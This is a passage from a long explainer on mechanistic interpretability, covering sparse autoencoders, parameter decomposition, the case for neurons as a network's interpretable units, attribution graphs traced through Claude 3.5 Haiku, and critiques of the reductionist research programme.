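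In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a language model with one layer and 512 neurons. The median neuron scored 0 out of a possible 14 for interpretability, which meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The autoencoder's features, one of which seemed to represent God, were far easier to understand.

The enthusiasm faded over the next two years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, teams that mapped the same model reported different features, and many features were vaguer than their labels. A feature labeled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God.

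### Features that depend on the autoencoder

Some of the disagreement comes from chance, because an autoencoder starts from random numbers and a different start can lead to a different dictionary. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same part of Llama 3 8B, with the same data and about 131,000 features each, shared only about 30% of their features.

The features found also depend on the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found a single feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. When they trained a larger dictionary on the same model, they found three, one of them mainly for digits. This is called feature splitting. It could simply mean that a larger dictionary reveals finer detail, as a stronger microscope would.

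But the penalty can cause splitting that has no basis in the network. Suppose a network represents a poodle with two perpendicular directions, each with strength 1, one for dogs in general and one for curly fur. It represents a terrier with the same dog direction and another one for wiry fur. A dictionary that matches the network represents a poodle with a total strength of 2. A dictionary with a single poodle direction, halfway between "dog" and "curly", needs a strength of only √2, or about 1.41, and the same is true for terriers. The penalty is therefore lower for a dictionary with separate entries for poodles and terriers and none for dogs in general, even though the network uses a general dog direction for both.

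Autoencoders also leave part of the activations unexplained, and the penalty makes some of this error unavoidable. If the dictionary contains exactly the right direction for an activation of strength 1, training chooses the reconstructed strength f to minimise (1 − f)² + λf, so the best f is 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, f is 0.9, and the reconstruction misses a tenth of the activation. Newer designs avoid this by limiting how many directions can be active instead of penalising their strengths, but their reconstructions are still incomplete. In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computation.

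Common aggregate scores for autoencoders do not show whether the features are real. Autoencoders trained on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, can score similarly to autoencoders trained on working networks. Some features of trained networks clearly come from learning, but identifying them takes more careful tests.

The features can still be useful, since an engineer can steer a model with one whether or not another autoencoder would have found it. But their instability is a serious problem for the claim that they are the network's parts.

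### Taking the weights apart

An autoencoder can find a feature in the activations, but as *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) points out, this doesn't directly reveal which weights create or use the feature. Training changes weights rather than activations, so some researchers think they should look for mechanisms in the weights.

The simplest piece of a layer's weights is a matrix of rank one, which measures how far the incoming activations point in a direction v and adds that amount of a direction u to the output. Any layer's weights are a sum of such pieces, but the same weights can be written as many different sums. For example, a layer that copies two numbers unchanged can be split into one piece for each number, or into pieces along any other two perpendicular directions.

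*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes several ways to choose the parts. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition looks for simple components that add up to the original weights, only a few of which are needed at a time. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition has the same goal but uses rank-one components and learns to estimate how much each one matters for a given input. Local Loss Landscape Decomposition looks for directions in parameter space that reconstruct gradients (the rates of change used in training) rather than the weights.

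*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) introduces a newer version called adversarial parameter decomposition. It argues that methods of this family should not suffer from feature splitting, because they require that switching off any combination of unneeded components leaves the output unchanged. For example, suppose a network handles every picture of a dog with a single weight of 3. A decomposition could split this into a poodle component of 3, a terrier component of 3 and a leftover of −3, which still add up to 3. This split fails the requirement. On a picture of a poodle, switching off both the terrier component and the leftover leaves 3, but switching off only the leftover leaves 6, and switching off only the terrier component leaves 0.

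The requirement is demanding, since 20 unneeded components can be combined in over a million ways. A stochastic method tests a random sample of these combinations, while an adversarial method searches for the combinations that do the most damage.

*Weights Read and Write Features* proposes a compromise called Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition, which splits the weights and activations jointly so that each piece of weight comes with a description of the features it reads or writes. The recorded activations also help choose among the many possible splits, because they show which directions the model uses. The method recovered pieces of weight for a circuit that researchers had described in 2022, which completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Recovering a known answer is a sensible first test, but it's weaker evidence that the method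 would find an unknown one. It would also help to know whether two runs with different random starts find the same pieces, since the autoencoders did badly on that test.

### Cammarata's case for neurons

The oldest candidate, the individual neuron, has new support. In language models, these neurons are in the MLP layers, which process each token (a word or piece of a word) separately, while attention layers move information between tokens. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with autoencoder features. If so, an important reason for using autoencoders disappears.

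In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Cammarata argues that he and others misread the early evidence for superposition. He calls this a working hypothesis. Cammarata had helped make the cat-and-car neuron famous, and was working at Goodfire, an interpretability startup, when he published the essay.

He now thinks that 4e:55 detects a V shape. A cat's face is pointed, and so is the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revision on 30 October clarified that the neuron does still detect cats and cars,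 and that they share the V shape.

The pool table and the bullet train are better evidence than the cats and cars that the neuron detects a shared feature, because an imaginative person can find something in common between almost any two things. If the neuron simply detected both cats and cars, there would be no reason to expect it to respond to objects that are neither. Cammarata says that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons of this kind, each of which detects a pose that cars, dogs and other objects can share.

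Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that first led him and Olah to propose superposition. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to be spread across a set of dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. He now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons, and he knows of no other published circuit with this structure.

InceptionV1's last layer was much harder to interpret than 4e:55, and almost none of its neurons made sense. Cammarata blames the network's architecture and the poor tools of the time. He retrained the network with the same size and training data, but added architectural improvements that others had developed to help deep layers learn. He found that 99–100% of its last-layer neurons became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small one might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one had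 neurons for specific cars. If lack of space caused superposition, he would have expected the small versions to combine unrelated things instead.

### Recursive generalization

Cammarata's alternative to superposition is recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually acquires related meanings as training continues. His example is a neuron in a language model that detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who examined the neuron only after training might think its meanings were unrelated.

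Other apparent mixtures may have a common feature that the observer has missed. In one large model, Cammarata found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to Bengali text and base64-encoded web addresses. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but the decoded addresses and the translated Bengali also contained "pr" words. Many neurons have meanings so narrow that they are easy to miss. One responds to the feeling of being proved right when a cheap purchase works better than an expensive one.

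The difference between the two explanations matters for the reductionist strategy. Under superposition, a neuron could represent almost any set of things that rarely occur together, so knowing one of its meanings gives no hint of the others. Under recursive generalization, a researcher who knows one meaning knows where to look for the rest.

Language models have to represent far more things than InceptionV1 does, so results from InceptionV1 cannot settle this question for them. Cammarata's evidence for language models is an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, that counts neuron poles instead of neurons. In most recent language models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, so it can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each sign is a pole. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs,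 and he does not yet understand another 2–4%.

### Why 1.7% and 90% are different measurements

In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *I Can See Everything* that the jump from this figure to the 90% was not "apples-to-apples". Several news reports set the two figures side by side, which makes it look as though researchers had gone from understanding almost nothing to almost everything.

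The old percentage came from GPT-2 XL, a much earlier model with 307,200 neurons. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron, and a language model then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* reports that the explanation captured more than half of the variance for 5,203 of these neurons.

A neuron can have one main job and still fail that test. Suppose its activation is 4 on the 1% of tokens that belong to its main job, 2 on another 5% that belong to weaker offshoots, and 0 otherwise. A perfect description of the main job would explain only 44% of the variance, because the offshoots, though weaker, are five times as common. The neuron would be uninterpretable by the 2023 standard, but someone who focuses on strong activations could fairly say that it has one main job.

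Counting poles instead of neurons also raises the figure. A neuron that does one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative has two jobs, but each of its two poles has only one. The AI tools used to judge neurons have also changed. Today's tools can run experiments on a neuron and decode a web address, which GPT-4 could not do from a short list of examples.

Cammarata has also re-examined GPT-2 XL. According to Hindustan Times, he now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have just one main meaning. This comparison is fairer because the model is the same and the sample's margin of error is only about four percentage points. But the standard has still changed from predicting activations to having one main meaning. Scoring new explanations of the same neurons with the 2023 test would show how much of the rise comes from better explanations.

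Cammarata estimates from small samples that about 97% of neurons are non-arbitrary when only strong activations are considered. He acknowledges in a footnote that the share depends on how many of the weaker activations one includes and on what one counts as "one thing". He considered leaving the number out, but early reviewers wanted a rough figure, and he asks readers to treat it as a rough guide.

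### How other researchers responded

Some of the warmest praise came from OpenAI employees, one of whom thought the essay might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had been discussing acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it. Interpretability researchers were mostly less enthusiastic about the essay.

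Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he thinks Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata concedes some of this in the footnote. He answers that the exact number matters less than why things share a neuron. That is reasonable, but it makes his argument depend less on the audit and more on recursive generalization, for which his evidence is mostly striking examples.

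Nanda also worries that even if researchers can make sense of some of what a neuron does, it will be hard to guarantee that nothing is missing. He suggests that a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with something that represents socks. A partial answer in the essay is that each explained neuron constrains the explanations of those around it, like words in a crossword, so understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the worrying parts. That could be true, but nobody knows whether every part of a network has an explanation, the way every square in a crossword has an answer.

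*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks people can explain less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. This is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because someone could identify the main function of nearly every neuron and still not know how millions of neurons together produce an answer. Cammarata himself calls it "highly speculative" that studying neurons and their connections might be most of what interpretability needs.

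Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. A hunch is much the same as a working hypothesis, though, and Cammarata had promised a technical paper with the measurements.

### The technical paper

That paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, appeared on 10 November 2026. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to only a few groups of neurons, called experts. Their claim is more careful than the essay's. They write that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic", but that a neuron's important activations have a small number of functions, which a short description can cover.

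Researchers first switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass through the model, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later neurons use its output, and grouped the results by function. Most neurons had either one function or one that mattered far more than the others.

AI agents also experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could tell a passage that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Finding such passages in ordinary text would be harder because they are rare. If a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 100, and a judge is right about 95% of passages of either kind, only about one in six of the passages it flags will activate the neuron. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate strong activations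 token by token. When the researchers switched off a neuron and substituted the simulated values, they repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture something the model uses, but leave out about a quarter of it.

The loss figure came from a single model. On 28 November, a group using the name inneratom-ai extended the test to 23 models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026). They measured how many neurons each model must keep per token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The group also recounted the neurons in Goodfire's model, where Tigges and colleagues had left untouched one expert that is active for every token. Counting that expert raises the share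 kept from about 8% to about 18%, or to 12% if all the neurons are selected from a single pool.

The post is the group's first on the forum LessWrong, and it had no comments on the day it appeared, so nobody there had checked the numbers. The group hasn't tested whether 90% of poles have one job, but plans to do so next. The post still makes Hilton's point more concrete. Larger models may have neurons that are easier to label, yet explaining a single token may require many more of them.

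### What a neuron writes

Most of these studies look at what makes a neuron fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 23 November 2026) instead examines what a neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name John when it fires for questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel, a pairing that otherwise seems as arbitrary as cats and cars.

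In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers when they moved it between layers. These results support treating neurons as the network's parts more directly than a list of the texts that activate them does, since later parts of the network can only use what a neuron writes. However, a neuron that writes unrelated things in different contexts would still pass the first test, because it never writes them at once. A researcher would need to know the context to say what such a neuron does.

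Language models also have attention layers, which contain weights but no MLP neurons. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, predicts that no single tool will be best for every part of a model. He expects neurons to work fairly well for MLP layers and parameter decomposition to work fairly well for attention. He expects features with several dimensions each to suit the running list of activations that the layers read from and add to. For example, a vision model represents a rabbit in a few dimensions, with its ears in one place and its face in another.

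Even within the MLP layers, knowing what each neuron writes doesn't fully explain how a model stores a fact. Shone and Dunlap usually had to alter many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. Most of those neurons represented something related to the fact, so they can be interpreted individually, but no single neuron stores the fact.

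## How much of a network's behaviour can be explained from its parts?

Even when researchers know what each neuron outputs, they still have to work out how the neurons combine to produce an answer. They have done this almost completely for a few small networks, each trained on one mathematical task. For large language models, they have partial explanations of some answers and no useful explanation of many others.

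### A network that adds by rotating

The most complete explanation so far is of a network that learned modular addition. In addition modulo 113, the numbers start again at 0 after 112, like the hours on a clock, so 60 + 70 is 17. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on this task. The network had one attention layer, one MLP layer and more than 200,000 parameters, and it learned from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

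Nobody told the network how to add. By studying its weights, the researchers found that it places the numbers on circles and adds their angles. On one of these circles, the number n sits 14n/113 turns from the start. For 60 + 70, the method works as follows:

1. The first weights turn each number into the cosine and sine of its angle. The number 60 goes to 156 degrees, or (−0.914, 0.405), and 70 goes to 242 degrees, or (−0.468, −0.884).
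2. The attention and MLP layers combine these using the rules for adding angles. The cosine of the sum is (−0.914)(−0.468) − (0.405)(−0.884), or about 0.785. The sine is (0.405)(−0.468) + (−0.914)(−0.884), or about 0.619. These belong to an angle of 38 degrees, which is 156 + 242 minus a full turn.
3. The last weights score every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and 38 degrees. The number 17 sits at 38 degrees, so it scores 1.

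One circle is not enough, because 9 and 25 are about 3 degrees from 17 and score 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles, using 14 on the first and 35, 41, 42 and 52 on the others. If all five count equally, 17 scores 5, 9 and 25 score about 1.4, and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6.

Nanda and colleagues first checked whether the weights and activations had the structure that this method requires. The weights that encode the input numbers contained substantial amounts of only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the later layers used five of those. A formula with a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in activation for 433 of the 512 MLP neurons.

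They then replaced those 433 neurons with their formulas, which raised the loss by only 3%. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss substantially, while deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%. The original loss was only about 2 in 10 million, so the 3% and 70% changes are tiny in absolute terms. In a more convincing test, the researchers removed the ten directions in the neurons' activations that carry the five cosines and five sines. The loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by guessing at random among the 113 answers.

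The explanation also accounted for a delayed jump in accuracy, which researchers call "grokking". The network soon memorised its training examples but did badly on new ones until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, so they measured how well earlier versions did with only those frequencies and how well they did without them. They found that the circuit formed gradually between passes 1,400 and 9,400. The jump came afterwards, as weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, removed what the network had memorised.

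Decomposition can explain a sudden change in a macroscopic variable. However, Nanda and colleagues could not have predicted when the change would happen, because their measurements relied on frequencies they had identified in the fully trained network.

Even a simple algorithm can be hard to recognise. Earlier studies of modular multiplication found that all the frequencies seemed to matter, which suggested a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that these studies used the wrong set of waves. Multiplication becomes addition if each number is written as a power of a suitable base. Modulo 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. The numbers 2 and 6 are the second and third powers, so adding 2 and 3 shows that their product is the fifth power, which is 5. The paper analyses the network with waves suited to this ordering and finds that only a few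 frequencies matter and the neurons fall into clear groups.

Both successes depended on mathematics that people already knew. Someone who didn't know about sines and cosines could have studied the same weights for a long time without seeing a method for addition. Nobody has a comparable theory of how to write a letter or answer a medical question. Nanda and colleagues also point out that their analysis took a lot of manual effort, even though the network solves the task with a single circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) notes that some networks learn other algorithms for the same task.

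### Tracing one answer through Claude

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied a far larger network, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then one of Anthropic's commercial language models. They used a tool called an attribution graph, which tries to show how the model arrived at one answer to one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to build one:

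1. Researchers train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP layers. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations, but a transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, so it can stand in for the layer. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token.
2. They run the model on the prompt and record every difference between the transcoder's output and the model's. They add these differences back as "error nodes", which make the two match exactly but have no interpretation. They also hold fixed how much each attention layer reads from each token.
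3. The effect of one feature on another is now its activation multiplied by a fixed number. For example, a feature with an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 1 to the feature it connects to. The graph has a node for each active feature and an arrow for each contribution.
4. A program removes the least important nodes. This typically leaves about a tenth of them and explains about 20% less of the behaviour. The researchers then group features with related meanings by hand.
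5. They test the resulting explanation by changing features in the original model.

When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answers "Austin". The graph suggested that it had both memorised this answer and worked it out by identifying the state as Texas and then recalling the capital. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". Other arrows ran directly from Dallas to Austin.

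Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the Dallas features in Haiku itself. This weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital largely unaffected, and the model named other states' capitals. When the researchers instead replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found using a question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas features helped produce the answer. If they had merely accompanied it, as lactic acid production accompanied muscle contraction, swapping them would not have produced the capital of California.

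The researchers also used the method to study how Haiku writes verse. They gave it a line ending in "grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began, although the researchers had expected the model to improvise until it reached the last word. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". They found features for planned words in about half the poems they studied.

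Haiku does ordinary addition less tidily than the small network does modular addition. For 36 + 59, one group of features detects a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and produces a final digit of 5. Other features estimate the size of the answer. A rough estimate is enough, because 95 is the only number between 86 and 104 that ends in 5. Ameisen and colleagues describe the pattern as a graph of heuristics rather than a single coherent procedure. They add that other researchers have found evidence of rotations in language models too, and that the two descriptions may be partly compatible.

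### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and they say even those capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate of a quarter is their own impression rather than a standard test result, so another group might have reported a different figure.

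The most serious gap is attention. The graphs show what information moves from one token to another, but not why. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War with "B", the graph shows that the model copied the letter from the option with the correct date. It doesn't show how the model identified the correct date, which is the step that most needs explaining.

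The transcoder's errors hide other steps. Haiku refused a request, written with scrambled capital letters, for malware, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace how the model recognised the request. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, although these can matter. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and when it does answer, this is partly because other features suppress them.

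Many features are also narrower than the concepts researchers want to use. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during", and no single feature was active for all twelve. Researchers can group features by hand to deal with this, but grouping takes time and adds their judgement to the explanation.

Ameisen and colleagues also measured how closely the transcoder resembles the network it replaces, using a smaller language model with 18 layers. Without correction for errors, the version with the transcoder chose the same next token as the original model on 50% of prompts. They had left out prompts where the model was very confident or wrong, so overall agreement could be higher. In a separate test, they made the same change in the original model and in the version used for the graphs. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences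 grew considerably over the following layers. A long chain of steps in a graph is therefore less trustworthy than a short one, unless someone has tested it in the original model.

These limitations come partly from the transcoder, which the rest of the procedure doesn't depend on. Ameisen and colleagues note that MLP neurons could replace the transcoder's features, though neurons scored worse on the paper's measures. Researchers who returned to neurons in 2026 have made a stronger case for them.

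### Training a network to have simpler circuits

In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers that are easier to take apart, instead of improving the tools for analysing networks. They forced most of the weights to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. They then isolated the circuit for each of several simple tasks by removing everything the task didn't need.

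One task was to close a piece of text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A person can follow each step of the circuit for this task. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention layer then uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and the second neuron's signal to copy its type.

At a given size, networks with fewer nonzero weights had simpler circuits but were less capable, and the researchers had trouble keeping the circuits simple in networks with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. The results show that training can bring a network closer to being nearly decomposable, in Simon's sense, but they are only weak evidence that ordinarily trained networks have equally simple circuits.

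### Thousands of explanations for one small network

The circuit for quotation marks may not be the only explanation of what the network does, because other circuits might pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such alternatives in networks small enough for a computer to check nearly every possibility.

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check separately for A without B and for B without A. Both algorithms always give the right answer, but their intermediate steps differ. When both inputs are 1, one of the first algorithm's two conditions holds, while neither of the second's does.

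Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits inside this one network that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They found an average of about 536 ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logical steps, or 45,543 in total. They also started from the two algorithms and looked for neurons that might carry them out, accepting a match only if changing the neurons affected the output exactly as changing the corresponding step would. They still found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

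When the researchers increased the number of neurons per hidden layer from two to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. Davies and Khakzar (2024) report in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that researchers can also find different circuits for the same behaviour in language models, depending on how they do the analysis.

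However, unusually many explanations can fit XOR, because there are only four inputs to account for, apart from some added noise. The modular addition network has 12,769 possible inputs with 113 scores for each, and the explanation based on circles accounts for 95% of the variance in those scores. Méloux and colleagues' results suggest that extra requirements reduce the number of explanations. When they trained one network to compute several logical functions at once, the number fell, though the decline levelled off after about four functions. They also count the same algorithm in two different places in the network as two incompatible explanations. This is reasonable for someone who wants to edit the network, but the distinction matters less to someone who only wants to know the algorithm.

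Their results still undermine the common argument in research on circuits that a network relies on a small circuit if that circuit can reproduce its behaviour. Other circuits might reproduce the behaviour too. Researchers should also test what happens when they remove only the circuit, as Nanda and colleagues did with their ten directions.

### Why finding the smallest circuit is hard

Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate. Finding the smallest circuit can also be extremely difficult. Even a small network has far too many subsets of neurons to test them all. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, asked whether an algorithm could avoid searching through them.

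Two versions of the problem of finding a small circuit that reproduces a network's behaviour have been proved NP-hard. The first is to decide whether a network contains a circuit of at most a given size that produces the same output as the whole network for one particular input. In the second, the circuit must match the network's output for every input. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no algorithm can solve every case of either problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size.

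The proof turns a known hard problem into a question about circuits. Suppose we want to know whether a crowd contains three people who all know one another. Adolfi and colleagues describe a network with one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. It contains a sufficient circuit of eight neurons (three people, three pairs and the extra two) exactly when three such people exist. The same works for larger groups. A fast method for finding small circuits would therefore also find groups of mutual acquaintances quickly, which computer scientists have long believed to be impossible.

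Adolfi and colleagues also proved that even nearly minimal circuits are hard to find. No fast algorithm can always find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, whatever that number is. For some percentage margins, no fast algorithm can always get that close either.

These proofs cover all possible networks, including ones designed to encode a puzzle about acquaintances. They don't show that the networks people actually train are equally hard to analyse, since training might produce regularities that make the search easier. The circles in the addition network are such a regularity. Nanda and colleagues used the repeating patterns in the weights to decide where to look, so they did not have to search through subsets of 512 neurons. The proofs also don't rule out finding a useful circuit that is larger than necessary. Adolfi and colleagues conclude that practical methods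 will need to exploit extra knowledge about the problem or restrict the kind of network. OpenAI's sparse transformers are an example of such a restriction, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated methods with provable guarantees.

### Hendrycks and Hiscott's case against the project

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that researchers should not expect to find understandable circuits in large models. They describe AI models as complex systems, whose huge numbers of components interact through many weak, nonlinear connections. Meteorologists don't follow every molecule of air, and psychologists rarely explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should likewise begin with higher-level properties.

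They also argue that a model can't be compressed into an explanation short enough to understand without leaving things out. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a much simpler program could presumably replace it. A short explanation will often omit the unusual cases where a model is most likely to be dangerous.

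Finally, they say the field has a poor record. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months on a circuit in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and their explanation became less accurate when the format of the task changed slightly. In the language model BERT, a neuron seemed to have one clear meaning on one set of sentences and a different meaning on another.

The analogy with weather seems weaker than it first appears. Forecasters' computer models still break the atmosphere into parts, using millions of boxes instead of molecules, and calculate how neighbouring boxes affect one another. Whether language models have a similar intermediate level is an empirical question. The reductionist strategy will fail if every component interacts weakly with countless others, but Hendrycks and Hiscott largely assume that networks work this way rather than measure it. They mention that models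 often keep most of their behaviour after someone removes entire layers, which fits their view but would also happen if the models had backup parts.

The argument from compression is a convincing objection to the idea that a language model could have a short, complete explanation. The addition network supports it, since its explanation fits on a page and one line of ordinary code could replace the network. But a partial explanation doesn't have to contain everything the model has learned. The graph for Dallas explains one answer, and researchers used it to change that answer in a way they had predicted. The difficulty with unusual cases remains, because nobody can tell from a partial explanation whether the missing part matters.

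Defenders of the field can also point to progress since the article appeared. One of the article's objections concerned the labour involved, and AI agents can now do much of that work, as they did in Goodfire's study of neurons. Even in 2025, Lindsey and colleagues found that when the method worked, a trained person could usually see the overall picture in an attribution graph within an hour or two. Reducing the labour makes it possible to study many more parts, but it doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are complete or that together they form an explanation people can follow.

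Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering instead, in which researchers read and change patterns of activity across many neurons without first working out the circuits. This approach is not sharply distinct from the reductionist one, because adding a direction to a model's activations is much like turning up a feature. Research on internal parts can also lead to a description of the whole. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported large-scale organisation inside a language model that they describe as a "global workspace", a term from cognitive science for a shared store that makes information available to many processes.

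### DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed direction in 2025 but kept studying the insides of models. In March, it announced that it would put less effort into sparse autoencoders. In one of its tests, a method based on them had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. In December, Neel Nanda and his colleagues set out a "pragmatic" approach. They now start from a problem that matters for AI safety, choose a task on which they can measure progress, and try the simplest method first. Nanda had reverse engineered the addition network, so he knew how much work a complete explanation takes.

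Having several explanations is less of a problem under this approach. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who wants only to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation, as long as the one they have works. Measurable tasks also guard well against features whose labels merely sound right. But two explanations that work equally well on one task can lead to different predictions in a new situation. A pragmatic researcher therefore still needs a reason to expect a method to keep working when the situation changes, and knowing the mechanism is one of the best.

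Researchers had not settled on one approach by late 2026. Nanda's team concentrated on measurable tasks, while Goodfire was trying to describe neurons across whole models. The published percentages do not settle the matter either, because some are shares of prompts, some of a neuron's effect and others of everything that happens inside a model.

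## Which simple laws hold for trained networks, and why?

A company can forecast a language model's average loss before training it, without knowing what any of its neurons will do. Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, see forecasts like this as the start of a "learning mechanics" that would calculate such quantities from a network's architecture, data and training rule. They want predictions about typical networks that experiments could refute, and they accept that the theory will leave out most of the detail. They offer five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging:

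1. Theorists can solve the training of some simplified networks exactly.
2. Networks become easier to analyse in certain limits, such as infinite width.
3. Some aggregate quantities, including the loss, follow simple empirical laws.
4. Researchers can work out how the settings people choose before training, called hyperparameters, affect it.
5. Different networks trained on different data show some of the same behaviour.

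The network with two neurons is an example of the first line if it no longer replaces negative values with zero. Its output is then w₁w₂x. Suppose the correct output is sx, both weights start out equal and tiny, and the training steps are very small. The product u = w₁w₂ then obeys

du/dt = 2u(s − u).

At first u barely changes, then it rises quickly and levels off at s. Starting from 0.001, u reaches half its final value at time 1.3 if s is 3 and at time 3.5 if s is 1. Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that larger linear networks behave similarly under suitable starting conditions, learning the strongest patterns in the data first.

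Simon and colleagues also explain why very small training steps leave w₁² − w₂² unchanged. Doubling w₁ and halving w₂ doesn't change the output, and continuous symmetries of this kind produce conserved quantities, as they do in physics. Larger steps break the law slightly. In the training step worked through at the start, the difference fell from 0.75 to 0.63.

Language models are much more complicated than this, and Simon and colleagues expect a theory of them to take considerable time. However, some regularities do hold for large networks.

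### A formula for the loss

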